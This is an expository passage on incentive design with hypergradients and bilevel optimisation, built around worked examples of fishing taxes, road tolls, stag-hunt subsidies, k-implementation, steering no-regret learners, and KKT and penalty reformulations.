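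The designer can also tax the firms at separate rates. Raising only firm 1's rate by a small unit lowers its draw by 2/3 of that unit and raises firm 2's by 1/3. If firm 2 kept its draw fixed, firm 1 would cut its own by 1/2. But firm 2 responds to that cut by drawing 1/4 more, firm 1 then cuts another 1/8, and so on. The inverse matrix adds up all these rounds. The firms respond most strongly when the designer raises one rate and lowers the other by the same amount, which shifts their draws by a full unit in opposite directions. Under a common tax, the response is a third as large because each firm's cut makes the resource more valuable to the other.

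The designer's objective f(θ, x) can depend on the incentives directly and through the agents' actions. The hypergradient includes both effects:

df/dθ = ∇_θ f + (dx*/dθ)ᵀ ∇_x f.

For joint earnings in the fishing example, the direct term is zero. At zero tax, both entries of ∇_x f are −4, so the formula gives 2 × (−1/3) × (−4) = 8/3, the rate found earlier. At the best tax, p = 3, ∇_x f is zero, so the hypergradient is also zero.

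A designer maximising revenue has the objective f = pX, where X is the total draw. The direct effect of a higher tax is X, which is positive as long as anyone is fishing, so a designer who ignored the agents' response would keep raising the tax. The agents' response contributes −2p/3, and the two effects cancel at p = 6.

When there are many incentives, computing the full matrix dx*/dθ is wasteful, because the designer only needs its product with ∇_x f. The designer can instead solve one linear system, (D_x v)ᵀ w = ∇_x f, and then compute ∇_θ f − (D_θ v)ᵀ w. For the two firms at zero tax, both entries of w are 4/3, and their sum is again 8/3.

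*Optimizing Social Network Interventions via Hypergradient-Based Recommender System Design* (Kühne, De Pasquale et al., 2025) applies this shortcut to a problem with up to 3 million adjustable quantities. The designer is a recommender system that adjusts how strongly users influence each other, for example to reduce polarisation. Users repeatedly average their private opinions with the opinions their contacts express until the expressed opinions settle, a process that other researchers have interpreted as a game. Computing the full sensitivity matrix would require solving one linear system for each adjustable connection, whereas the shortcut requires solving only one in total. The algorithm found solutions within minutes on a graphics processor.

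### Kinks where an agent stops using an action

The derivation assumed that every agent could either raise or lower its action. If the designer taxes only firm 1, that firm's draw is 4 − 2p1/3, which reaches zero at p1 = 6, when firm 2 draws 6. Raising the tax further changes neither draw. But D_x v is still the same invertible matrix, so a designer who kept using the formula would predict negative draws for firm 1 and ever larger draws for firm 2.

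The correction is to hold fixed any action stuck at a limit and apply the formula to the others. Parise and Ozdaglar give a version that also handles limits involving several of an agent's actions at once, such as a budget. Their version requires that an agent stuck at a limit would strictly lose by moving away from it. This condition fails at p1 = 6, because firm 1 draws nothing and its marginal payoff is also zero. Firm 1 would start drawing again if the tax were slightly lower, but a slightly higher tax has no effect, so the response map has a kink there and no derivative. The map is still continuous under strong monotonicity, because Parise and Ozdaglar prove that the equilibrium then moves by at most a fixed multiple of the change in incentives. The multiple is inversely proportional to α.

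The equilibrium in the previous section's road network has a kink at zero toll. With 12,000 drivers, road C is empty even though it takes 6 minutes, the same as A and B. A small toll on A sends some drivers to C, while a small subsidy on A leaves C empty. The table shows the rates of change per minute of toll on A, calculated from each side of zero.

| | From the subsidy side | From the toll side |
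|---|---|---|
| Thousands of drivers on A | −1/2 | −2/3 |
| Thousands of drivers on B | +1/2 | +1/3 |
| Thousands of drivers on C | 0 | +1/3 |
| Total travel time (thousand driver-minutes) | 0 | −2 |

A small toll would reduce total travel time by 2,000 driver-minutes per minute of toll, but a designer who left C out of the calculation because nobody was using it would get a derivative of zero and conclude that the toll was pointless. Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents*, exclude such cases from their analysis of tolls on general networks by assuming that every route with the lowest combined travel time and toll carries some traffic. This assumption is common in transport research and makes the flow on each link differentiable.

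Larger networks can have many kinks. *Phase Transitions of the Price-of-Anarchy Function in Multi-Commodity Routing Games* (2023) describes inefficiency as changing smoothly as traffic demand grows, except at points where the set of cheapest routes changes. When travel times are straight-line functions of traffic, equilibrium flows are piecewise linear in demand and may have exponentially many breakpoints, according to the literature review in *A sensitivity analysis for the price of anarchy in non-atomic congestion games* (2020). These results concern changes in demand, not tolls, but tolls also change which routes are cheapest. A toll picked at random is unlikely to fall exactly on a kink, but a derivative calculated near a kink is reliable only for small changes.

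### When the matrix has no inverse

The formula also fails when D_x v becomes singular (has no inverse). Parise and Ozdaglar give an example with two competitors, each choosing an effort between 1 and 5. The best response to a rival's effort z is 1 + γz(5 − z), capped at 5, where γ measures how strongly the competitors react to each other. Each competitor therefore works harder as the rival's effort rises to 2.5, and less hard as it rises further.

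Their general condition guarantees a unique equilibrium for γ below 0.2, but the equilibrium remains unique up to about 0.487, with both competitors making the same effort. Above that threshold, two more equilibria appear, in which one competitor works hard and the other does little. At the threshold, D_x v is [[−1, −1], [−1, −1]], which is singular.

In the formula, the response to a subsidy for one competitor grows without limit as γ approaches the threshold, while the response to a common subsidy barely changes. At γ = 0.465, the off-diagonal entries are about −0.9. A small subsidy for competitor 1 alone then raises its effort at a rate of 5.3 per unit of subsidy and lowers the rival's at a rate of 4.7. The same subsidy for both raises each one's effort at a rate of only 0.53. Past the threshold, the designer also has to work out which equilibrium the competitors will reach, which the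 next section covers.

### A convex goal can become non-convex

Many designers want to minimise a loss that is convex in the agents' actions, such as total travel time. Convexity is useful because any point where the slope is zero is then a global minimum. But the designer chooses incentives, and the loss may not be convex in the incentives.

The designer's loss can be nonconvex in the reward even when the game is strongly monotone and no constraint binds. Suppose an agent's marginal cost of effort x is x + x³, the designer pays a reward θ per unit of effort, and the designer's loss is (x − 1)² because it wants an effort of 1. Rewards of 2, 10, 30 and 68 produce efforts of 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the losses are 0, 1, 4 and 9. The loss rises by 0.15 per unit of reward between 10 and 30 but by only about 0.13 between 30 and 68, whereas the slope of a convex function never falls.

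This kind of non-convexity does little harm, because the agent always responds to the reward and the slope is zero only at the correct reward of 2. *Incentive Design without Hypergradients* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) establishes the facts needed for a more general version. Its designer sets a separate rate for each agent and has an objective f that depends only on the agents' actions. If the game is strongly monotone and the equilibrium lies strictly inside the agents' limits, the response matrix dx*/dθ is invertible. The hypergradient is the transpose of this matrix multiplied by ∇_x f, so it is zero only when ∇_x f is zero. If f is also convex in the actions, any point where the hypergradient is zero gives the designer the best outcome.

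Therefore, if the loss is convex in the incentives or the response matrix is invertible, a designer following the hypergradient stops only at an optimum. Maheshwari and colleagues construct a small routing game where neither condition holds.

### The two-road counterexample

One unit of traffic travels between two points connected by two roads. The travel time on each road equals the share of traffic using it, x1 or x2, and the designer charges tolls p1 and p2. When both roads are in use, x1 + p1 = x2 + p2, which gives

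x1 = (1 − d)/2, where d = p1 − p2.

If the tolls differ by 1 or more, everyone takes the road with the lower toll. Total travel time is x1² + x2², where x1 and x2 are the shares of traffic on the two roads. It is convex in these shares and lowest when traffic splits equally. As a function of the difference in tolls, d, it is (1 + d²)/2 when d is between −1 and 1, and 1 otherwise.

| Toll difference d | Share on road 1 | Total travel time | Slope with respect to p1 |
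|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | drops from 1 to 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The function is not convex, because its value at d = 1 is higher than 0.75, the average of its values at 0 and 2. The response matrix is not invertible either. When the tolls differ by more than 1, all its entries are zero. Maheshwari and colleagues point to this region, but the matrix is not invertible for smaller differences either, because raising both tolls equally changes nobody's route. For smaller differences, the lack of invertibility does no harm, because equal increases do not affect travel time.

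The main problem is that a designer can get stuck in the flat region. If it starts with tolls of 2 and 0, everyone takes road 2, so it calculates a hypergradient of zero and stops, even though total travel time is at its maximum. The hypergradient is zero throughout the flat region and also when the tolls are equal, so almost all the toll pairs at which such a designer could stop are bad. A designer that starts with tolls less than 1 apart and adjusts them in moderate steps reaches equal tolls. Maheshwari and colleagues propose a different rule, based on externalities and explained in a later section, whose only resting point in this game is a toll of 1/2 on each road.

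Joint earnings in the fishing example also have a flat region. When the tax rate is above 12, nobody fishes, so joint earnings are zero and lowering the tax slightly doesn't change them.

The counterexample is consistent with the theorems that prove gradient methods converge to the best incentive, because those theorems assume that such cases do not arise. Liu and colleagues have two main convergence theorems, one for unconstrained games and one for games like this one, in which agents divide a fixed total. Both require the designer's loss at equilibrium to be strongly convex in the incentives. They say their method can still converge to a local minimum without convexity, but every toll inside the flat region is a local minimum in the weak sense that no nearby toll is better. Maheshwari and colleagues list similar convexity assumptions in work by Mojica-Nava and colleagues, Chen and colleagues,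 Poveda and colleagues, Ochoa and Poveda, and Li and colleagues. They identify the other assumption, an invertible response matrix, in two 2009 papers by Alpcan and co-authors.

Restricting the tolls can restore convexity. If the designer fixes p2 at zero and keeps p1 between −1 and 1, total travel time is (1 + p1²)/2, which is strongly convex. Limiting only the toll difference to 1 would not be enough for Liu and colleagues' theorems to apply, because travel time would still stay constant whenever both tolls rose by the same amount. To set such limits, the designer must know where the flat region begins, which depends on the agents' nominal costs. If travel times were twice as sensitive to traffic, for example, the flat region would begin at a toll difference of 2.

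## Choosing among several equilibria

In the game called a stag hunt, two hunters each choose between stag and hare. A hare is worth 3, and a hunter can catch one alone. A stag is worth 4 to each hunter, but catching it takes both, so a hunter who goes after it alone gets nothing. The table shows one hunter's payoff.

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 4 | 0 |
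| Hunt hare | 3 | 3 |

A hunter who switches alone drops from a payoff of 4 to 3 if both were hunting stag, and from 3 to 0 if both were hunting hare. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria. In a third equilibrium, each hunter chooses stag with probability 3/4. Both hunters prefer the stag equilibrium, but a hunter who is less than 75% sure that the partner will hunt stag does better with hare. A designer who wants them to hunt stag can't predict the outcome from a response map, because the same incentive is compatible with several outcomes.

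### Optimistic and pessimistic designers

An optimistic designer assumes that the agents will settle on the equilibrium that is best for the designer. In the notation of the general problem, it minimises f(θ, x) over both the incentives θ and the equilibria x in S(θ). A pessimistic designer prepares for the worst equilibrium, so it minimises

max f(θ, x) over x in S(θ).

The optimistic and pessimistic solutions are also known as strong and weak Stackelberg equilibria. *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (2025) describes the optimistic designer as treating the agent as a collaborator and the pessimistic one as treating it as an adversary. Coniglio, Gatti and Marchesi (2018), in *Computing a Pessimistic Leader-Follower Equilibrium with Multiple Followers*, give an interpretation that suits groups of agents better, in which the agents need not care about the designer. The two calculations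 give the designer's best and worst cases, and so the narrowest range that is sure to contain the designer's result.

Suppose a joint stag hunt is worth 10 to the designer, who can pay a subsidy s to anyone who hunts stag. The optimistic designer pays nothing and expects 10. A subsidy of 3 or less doesn't guarantee the pessimistic designer a joint stag hunt, because a lone stag hunter would earn no more than the 3 from hunting hare, so both hunting hare is still an equilibrium. With a subsidy above 3, each hunter does better with stag whatever the other does, and the designer is sure to get 10 − 2s. A subsidy of 3.1 guarantees 3.8, and 3.01 guarantees 3.98. The pessimistic designer has no best subsidy, because it can always get closer to 4 by lowering the subsidy towards 3, but loses the guarantee at exactly 3.

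Coniglio and colleagues show that this happens in general when several agents respond to a designer who commits to a randomised strategy. Their algorithm therefore computes the limiting value and, if no strategy attains it, finds a strategy whose value is within a chosen margin of it.

Deepan, Kumam and Chaipunya (2026), in *Stability of ideal Nash equilibrium points in generalized multi-criteria games*, identify a condition that rules the problem out. Roughly, every equilibrium at the limiting incentive must also be the limit of equilibria at nearby incentives. The stag hunt violates this condition at s = 3, where it is an equilibrium for both players to hunt hare, although it is not one for any larger subsidy. Their theorem also explains the value of 4, which the designer gets if the subsidy is 3 and both players hunt stag, but the designer controls only the subsidy.

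The pessimistic problem also takes more work to solve. *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (2025) describes it as effectively a three-level task, because the designer must find the worst response to each incentive before comparing incentives.

If the designer can treat the hunters differently, it needs to subsidise only one of them. A hunter who receives slightly more than 3 for hunting stag will do so regardless of the partner. The partner then gets 4 from hunting stag and 3 from hunting hare, so the partner hunts stag too, and the designer's guarantee approaches 7. Subsidising one hunter is cheaper, but the partner has to know about the subsidy and trust the first hunter to respond to it.

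With a single agent, the choice between optimism and pessimism often matters much less. In the earlier hidden-effort example, a payment of 4 for success left the agent indifferent between working and not working, so calling it the cheapest sufficient payment optimistically assumed that the agent would work. A pessimistic designer would pay 4.01. The method of Wei and colleagues is also optimistic in this sense, because the designer picks among an agent's equally good plans. In the stag hunt, by contrast, no hunter is indifferent. A hunter who is the only one to leave the hare equilibrium loses 3, so a small payment would not change the hunter's choice.

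Von Stengel and Zamir show that the best optimistic and pessimistic values coincide in almost all finite games where a leader commits to a possibly randomised strategy and one follower responds. The strategy that achieves the optimistic value may still be fragile. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) prove in *Pure or Unstable* that when both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, with probability one the best optimistic strategy either involves no randomisation or leaves the follower with another best response that is worse for the leader. In the second case, the leader can move slightly away from the ideal strategy, as the designer does by paying 4.01. How far it should move depends on how precisely the follower optimises. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (2023) constructs a game where, if the follower may pick any nearly optimal action, the optimistic strategy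 does much worse than the best available one.

### Promises that cost nothing

The pessimistic designer overpays in the stag hunt because it subsidizes hunters who would have been content to hunt stag together without the subsidy. It could instead promise slightly more than 3 to anyone who hunts stag alone. Stag then earns 4 if the partner hunts stag and more than 3 if the partner hunts hare, while hare earns 3 in both cases. Both therefore hunt stag, and the designer pays nothing because neither hunts alone.

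Monderer and Tennenholtz developed this idea into a general theory, which they call k-implementation. Here k is the most the designer may have to pay once the agents respond. As before, their designer can pay but not charge, and it relies only on agents avoiding dominated actions, which some other action always matches and sometimes beats. For a finite game in which every agent has at least two actions, the least cost of implementing a combination of actions z is

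k(z) = Σ_i max over x_i of [U_i(x_i, z_−i) − U_i(z_i, z_−i)],

where U_i is agent i's nominal payoff and z_−i is what the others do under z. Each term is the most that one agent could gain by deviating from z alone.

The designer cannot do better than this. For z to be the only outcome left, z_i must be at least as good for agent i as any other action, whatever the others do. This includes the case where the others follow z, so if agent i could gain 2 by deviating from z, the designer must pay it at least 2 for staying. Paying agent i for other actions would only raise this minimum.

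The designer can also achieve this cost. At z, it pays each agent the most that agent could gain by deviating. For each case where other agents deviate from z, it promises agent i a payment for z_i large enough to make z_i strictly the best choice. The action z_i then never does worse than an alternative and does better whenever another agent deviates, so it dominates all of agent i's other actions. Everyone follows z, and the designer owes only the payments at z.

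At a pure Nash equilibrium nobody gains by deviating, so every term in the sum is zero and the designer can implement the equilibrium without paying anything. Implementing any other combination of pure strategies requires some payment.

A prisoner's dilemma shows what it costs to make other outcomes equilibria. Suppose two agents earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0. An agent gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator, so making mutual cooperation an equilibrium costs 2 + 2 = 4. Paying 2 to anyone who cooperates is enough, because cooperating against a cooperator then earns 5, the same as defecting. Cooperating against a defector earns 2, while defecting earns 1. Getting one agent to cooperate while the other defects costs only 1, because the cooperator could gain 1 by switching and the defector has no reason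 to switch.

Free implementation can also select an equilibrium when the agents disagree about which one they prefer. In an example from Monderer and Tennenholtz, two agents choose between a fast and a slow service provider. An agent alone on the fast one earns 6, and an agent alone on the slow one earns 4. If they share a provider, each earns half as much. Each agent would like to be the one on the fast provider. The designer promises to pay agent 1 10 if both choose the fast provider, and to pay agent 2 10 if both choose the slow one. Whatever the other does, agent 1 now earns more on the fast provider and agent 2 earns more on the slow one. They therefore choose different providers, and the designer makes no payment.

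As with any conditional payment, the designer needs credibility and the ability to observe actions, but credibility is harder to establish here because agents who always follow the plan never see the designer pay. A large promise also gives agents a reason to collude. If the two agents in the provider example could share money, they would do better by both choosing the fast provider and splitting 3 + 3 + 10 = 16 than by choosing different providers and earning 10 in total. Promises slightly above 1 to agent 1 and 4 to agent 2 would also lead them to choose different providers, without making collusion worthwhile.

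It is harder to check whether agents follow the target equilibrium when that equilibrium is random, because a designer who sees only that a hunter chose stag today cannot tell whether the hunter did so with probability 3/4. Monderer and Tennenholtz extend the free-implementation result to random equilibria for designers who can inspect the randomisation itself, such as an administrator who runs algorithms that users submit.

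The simple formula also applies only to a single target. If the designer would accept any outcome in some set, it must find which one is cheapest to isolate. Monderer and Tennenholtz's proof that this is computationally hard was wrong, but Deng, Tang and Zheng (2016) gave correct proofs in *Complexity and Algorithms of K-implementation*, showing that the problem is NP-complete. The problem remains NP-complete with only two agents if a random mixture of actions can also dominate an action.

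### Agents who learn from experience

Agents have to understand the whole payoff table to avoid dominated actions, but those who play repeatedly can get by without this if they shift towards actions that would have paid well in earlier rounds. An agent's regret after T rounds is the total payoff it would have earned from its best fixed strategy, given what the others did, minus the total it actually earned. Both totals include the designer's payments. Under a no-regret rule, regret grows more slowly than T, so average regret per round goes to zero. Many such rules keep regret within a constant multiple of √T.

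In the stag hunt, the designer must promise a lone stag hunter more than 3 to keep no-regret agents from hunting hare forever. At exactly 3, hare is a dominated action, so Monderer and Tennenholtz's agents would avoid it. But two no-regret agents could still hunt hare forever, since each would also have earned 3 by always hunting stag. At 3.01, each round in which both hunt hare adds 0.01 of regret, so if they always did so, their average regret would not fall to zero as a no-regret rule requires.

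Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2026), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, ask how much a designer has to pay to steer such agents when it knows only the game and a bound on their regret. They first prove that no fixed total budget works in every game. Their proof uses a coordination game, but the same reasoning applies to the stag hunt. Suppose the hunters first play whatever equilibrium the payments create, until their permitted regret is large. From then on, they hunt hare whenever that is an equilibrium under the current offer. When it is not, the designer must be offering some hunter more than 3 to hunt stag alone, so that hunter does so and collects the payment. A designer with a total budget of 300 can pay this fewer than 100 times, and once the money runs out, the hunters hunt hare forever. The regret from the paid rounds is bounded, and the hunters waited until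 their permitted regret was large enough to cover it.

The payments must therefore continue forever, but their average can still shrink to zero. For games where each agent moves once per round and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, Zhang and colleagues pay an agent who plays the target action a small bonus α, plus 1 if any other agent deviates from the target. The extra 1 protects the agent when others deviate, so with both payments the target action is better than any alternative by at least α in every round.

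An agent that strays in a fraction δ of the rounds then accumulates regret of at least αδT. If its regret cannot exceed R(T), δ is at most about R(T)/(αT). A larger bonus keeps agents closer to the target but costs more in each round. With n agents, Zhang and colleagues balance the two by setting

α = √ε, where ε = 4nR(T)/T.

The average payment to each agent and the gap between the observed and target frequencies of outcomes, summed over all outcomes, are then both at most 2√ε. For two agents with regret of at most √T, this bound is 0.18 after a million rounds and 0.018 after ten billion. Zhang and colleagues did not try to make the constants small, so actual agents may settle much sooner. The bound on the total payment still grows in proportion to T^(3/4), which is consistent with the fact that no fixed budget works.

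Games with several moves are harder because the designer may not see what an agent would have done at a point that play never reached. The rates in the table hold when regret is proportional to √T. They omit constants that depend on the game and apply to both the average payment and the gap from the target.

| Setting | Largest payment allowed in a round | Guaranteed rate |
|---|---|---|
| One move each | Fixed | T^(−1/4) |
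| Several moves, designer sees full strategies | Fixed | T^(−1/4) |
| Several moves, designer sees only the moves made | Fixed | None in general |
| Several moves, designer sees only the moves made | Grows as T^(1/8) | T^(−1/8) |

The impossible case comes from a stag hunt with n hunters. In each round, chance either gives one hunter a separate choice, where hare earns 1/2 and stag earns nothing, or starts a group hunt in which the hunters move one after another. The group hunt ends as soon as someone chooses hare, and it pays everyone 1 if nobody does. No hunter can tell which situation it is in. Suppose everyone currently hunts hare. Paying a hunter to choose stag in the separate choice would work, but the designer would have to keep paying once everyone hunted stag. The only other useful payment is for a group hunt where this hunter goes first and chooses stag and the next one chooses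 hare. That happens 1/n as often as the separate choice, so the payment must exceed n/2, which is more than any fixed cap allows when the group is large enough.

If the cap can grow, a simple scheme works. The designer pays everyone a small bonus when all the moves it saw followed the plan. Otherwise, it pays a large amount to each agent that followed the plan. In experiments on benchmark games, including small versions of poker, a fixed cap of 8 or less was usually enough to bring a standard learning algorithm exactly to the target in a finite number of rounds.

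All these guarantees are for equilibria in which agents don't randomise. Payments alone cannot always steer agents to an equilibrium in which they do, even if the average payment may shrink as slowly as the designer likes. Zhang and colleagues solve this by letting the designer also recommend actions privately. The designer then steers agents towards following the recommendations, using the same schemes. If it also has full view of the agents' strategies, it can compute the best equilibrium while steering towards it, at the slower rate of T^(−1/6). It still has to know the agents' nominal payoffs. A later section covers steering without that knowledge.

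### Rules that pick one equilibrium

A designer can adopt a theory of which equilibrium the agents will reach, instead of forcing them to a particular one. If the theory always selects a single equilibrium that varies smoothly with the incentives, the designer again has a response map and can compute hypergradients.

When the equilibria are isolated and each is locally stable, Liu and colleagues suggest following the one that the agents' own adjustment process reaches. Which one it reaches depends on where the agents start. For example, if two hunters gradually adjust how often they hunt stag and both start below 75%, they drift towards hunting hare.

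A different problem arises when there is a continuous range of equilibria. Suppose two roads always take 10 minutes each, however many drivers use them. Any division of the drivers is an equilibrium, and the smallest toll on one road moves everyone to the other. For such cases, Liu and colleagues assume that agents are imperfectly rational. Each agent chooses probabilities that maximise its expected payoff plus η times their entropy, a measure of randomness that is largest when all actions are equally likely. In the simplest version, the probability of an action is proportional to

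exp(payoff of the action / η).

Agents choose better actions more often, but not always, and η measures how noisy their choices are. When every agent responds in this way to the others' actual choice probabilities, the result is a quantal response equilibrium. If η is one minute, half the drivers take each road when there is no toll, and 27% take a road with a one-minute toll.

Liu and colleagues establish uniqueness for monotone games, a class that includes the two roads. The stag hunt is not monotone, because hunting stag becomes more attractive when the partner does it too. At η = 0.5 it has one quantal response equilibrium, in which each hunter chooses stag about 0.25% of the time. At η = 0.25 it has three, in which each hunter chooses stag almost never, 87% of the time or 97% of the time. A subsidy of 1 for hunting stag also creates three equilibria at η = 0.5, with stag chosen 2%, 50%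 and 98% of the time. A designer who checked for uniqueness only before introducing the subsidy would miss this. The equilibrium is unique for every common subsidy if η is at least 1, but the designer cannot choose how noisy the hunters are. A designer who assumes too much noise will calculate a smooth response that the actual hunters do not have.

Thoma and colleagues instead use correlated equilibria, because Nash equilibria are hard to compute and can form separate clusters that appear or disappear as the incentives change. In a correlated equilibrium, a device draws a combination of actions at random and privately tells each agent which action to take. The probabilities are chosen so that no agent can gain by disobeying its recommendation, given what the recommendation reveals about the others. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, agents must decide whether to obey before they see the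 recommendation. The conditions for a correlated equilibrium are linear in the probabilities, so any average of two correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium. Thoma and colleagues select the member of this convex set with the highest entropy, which is unique.

They also allow equilibria in which an agent could gain up to a small amount ε by disobeying. When ε is above zero, the selected equilibrium is differentiable with respect to the incentives almost everywhere. A later section covers the neural network method they build on this property.

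In the stag hunt, the rules disagree sharply. The table shows their predictions without any incentive, taking ε as zero.

| Assumption | Both hunt stag | One hunts each | Both hunt hare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Pessimistic | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Quantal response, η = 0.5 | below 0.01% | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| Maximum-entropy correlated equilibrium | 43% | 29% | 28% |

The maximum-entropy rule can also get the direction of the response wrong. A modest subsidy of 2 for hunting stag lowers its prediction for a joint stag hunt from 43% to 28%, so a designer relying on it would conclude that the subsidy discourages stag hunting. Without the subsidy, a hunter obeys a recommendation to hunt stag only if the partner is at least 75% likely to have received the same one. The subsidy lowers that requirement to 25%, so the rule can assign more probability to outcomes in which one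 hunter goes after the stag alone. Hunters who are told to hunt hare now need a higher probability that the partner will do the same, which raises the predicted share of joint hare hunts.

Thoma and colleagues defend correlated equilibrium by arguing that either the designer or a shared history of play can act as the coordinating device. They point out that some no-regret rules lead agents to the set of correlated or coarse correlated equilibria. That is a good reason to expect some member of the set, but not specifically the one with the highest entropy, since the set also includes the equilibrium in which both hunters always hunt hare. A designer who controlled the recommendations could tell both hunters to hunt stag, and they would have every reason to obey. But if the hunters have settled on hare and each expects the other to continue, a subsidy of 2 will not change what they do, whichever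 rule the designer used to choose it.

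## Rewriting two levels as one optimisation problem

Standard optimisation software takes an objective and a list of equations and inequalities, so it cannot directly handle the requirement that the agents play to equilibrium. A designer who knows the agents' payoffs can write that requirement as equations and inequalities, then use the software to solve for the incentives and the agents' actions together.

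### Replacing the equilibrium with its conditions

Suppose a single firm has the fishing ground to itself and earns x(12 − x) − px when it draws x units at a tax of p. If it draws slightly more, its profit falls at the rate s = 2x + p − 12. At the firm's best choice, s is zero if the firm fishes and may be positive if it does not, so

x ≥ 0, s ≥ 0, x·s = 0.

Because the payoff is concave, only the firm's best choice satisfies all three conditions. These are a small case of the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions. The requirement that one of two quantities be zero is called complementarity, and a game has one such pair for every limit an agent might reach. With two firms, s_i = 2x_i + x_j + p − 12, and there are four cases, depending on which firms fish.

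On a graph of x against s, the permitted points form an L whose corner is at a tax of 12, where the firm is about to stop fishing. The set is not convex, because a firm draws 6 units at a tax of 0 and none at a tax of 24, but does not draw 3 at a tax of 12.

The L shape also makes the test that solvers use to recognise an optimum unreliable. The test checks whether the gradients of the binding constraints balance the gradient of the designer's objective, and it is reliable only if the constraints satisfy a regularity condition called a constraint qualification. A common one requires a direction that moves away from every binding inequality while keeping the equations true to first order. If the firm draws 3 units, s ≥ 0 is binding, and moving away from it means raising s, which violates x·s = 0. Ye (2019) points out in *Constraint qualifications and optimality conditions in bilevel optimization*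 that this condition fails at every feasible point of such a problem.

Researchers have therefore developed weaker tests, but poor solutions can pass them. For example, a designer who wants to maximise the revenue px should set a tax of 6, which collects 18. A tax of 12 collects nothing, and lowering it would raise revenue, yet it fails only the strictest of the four tests that Ye lists.

Another problem arises when several limits bind at once. Suppose a firm lands as much fish as it can, each unit needs quay space and cold storage, and the designer provides 6 + θ units of quay and 6 − θ of storage. At θ = 0, both limits hold the firm to 6 units. The KKT conditions include a multiplier for each limit, which measures how much that limit holds the firm back, and here any split of the total between the two multipliers is valid. If the solver assigns the whole total to storage, storage must remain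 the binding limit at all nearby points, which excludes negative values of θ. A designer who only wanted less quay space would then appear to be at a local optimum, even though it could do better by lowering θ. Ye credits Dempe and Dutta with discovering that a local optimum of the rewritten problem need not be a local optimum of the original.

One way to handle the either-or conditions is to split the problem into cases. If the firm draws nothing, revenue is zero. If s = 0, revenue is p(12 − p)/2, whose maximum, 18, is therefore the global maximum. But 30 complementarity pairs produce more than a billion cases. Branch-and-bound algorithms avoid examining most of them. They drop some of the either-or conditions, which gives an upper limit on what the designer could achieve in a group of cases. If that limit is below the value of a solution already found, they discard the group.

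An integer variable z, equal to 0 or 1, can express the same choice inside a single model:

x ≤ Mz, s ≤ N(1 − z).

The constants M and N must be large enough to allow every outcome that can occur. For taxes between 0 and 20, M = 6 and N = 8 are sufficient. With M = 2, the solver would wrongly report a best tax of 8 and revenue of 16, because the model excludes draws above 2. Very large constants are safe, but they make the upper limits too loose for the solver to discard many cases.

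Another approach, which takes less computation, replaces x·s = 0 with x·s ≤ t for a small positive t, which restores regularity, and solves the problem repeatedly as t shrinks. In the example, the calculated tax is 6 + t/3 and the calculated revenue is 18 + t. At t = 3, the designer would charge 7 and expect the firm to draw 3 units, but it would really draw 2.5. The errors vanish as t goes to zero. In larger problems, however, this approach may find only a local optimum, whereas branching can prove that a solution is the best one.

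### Comparing agents with their best response

If an agent's payoff isn't concave, the KKT conditions can accept even a local minimum of it. The value-function form avoids this by comparing the agent's payoff with the highest payoff available to it. For the single firm and taxes up to 12, the highest profit is V(p) = (12 − p)²/4, so the firm's shortfall when it draws x is

q(p, x) = V(p) − [x(12 − x) − px] = (x − (12 − p)/2)².

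The designer then maximises its objective subject to q ≤ 0.

To use this constraint in a gradient method, the designer needs the derivative of V. A small tax increase costs the firm that amount on every unit it draws. The firm also adjusts its draw, but a small adjustment from the optimum does not change its profit to first order. Therefore V′(p) = −x*(p), where x*(p) = (12 − p)/2 is the firm's best response. The designer needs to compute this response but not the matrix of sensitivities that the hypergradient requires.

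However, the shortfall q is never negative, so every feasible point minimises it, and if q is smooth, its gradient is zero there. At the revenue-maximising solution, p = 6 and x = 3, revenue would still rise if the designer could raise either number alone, and a constraint with zero gradient cannot offset that increase in the solver's test. *Accelerated Fully First-Order Methods for Bilevel and Minimax Optimization* (2024) gives an example where no true solution passes the test, even though the agent's problem is strongly convex. According to *Inverse Optimal Control with Convex Features and Box Constraints* (2026), the standard constraint qualifications fail at every feasible point of both the KKT form and the value-function form.

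The designer can instead subtract from its objective a penalty proportional to the shortfall. If the objective is revenue, px, the designer maximises px − λq over p and x together, where λ is the penalty weight.

| Penalty weight λ | Tax | Draw in the calculation | Draw the firm would choose | Actual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 16 |
| 10 | 6.32 | 3.16 | 2.84 | 17.95 |
| 100 | 6.03 | 3.02 | 2.98 | 18.00 |

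No finite weight gives exactly 6, because if the calculation assumes a draw that is too high by a small amount d, calculated revenue rises in proportion to d but the shortfall is only d². A finite weight is enough under a condition called partial calmness, which *Theoretical and numerical comparison of the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker and value function reformulations* (2020) uses to move the constraint into the objective. Roughly, the designer's gain from violating the constraint must be at most a fixed multiple of the shortfall. This would hold if the firm could draw at most one unit, worth 1 to it. Charging 1 + d for that unit would earn the designer an extra d and create a shortfall of d, so any weight above 1 would give the right tax.

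In a game, the designer can penalise the sum of what each agent could gain by deviating alone. This sum, called the Nikaido-Isoda function, also sets the cost of k-implementation and is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. When the two fishing firms each draw 3 units, it is 2 × 2.25 = 4.5 without a tax and zero with a tax of 3. *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* (Shen, Yang and Chen, 2024) builds a penalty from this function for two-player zero-sum games at the lower level.

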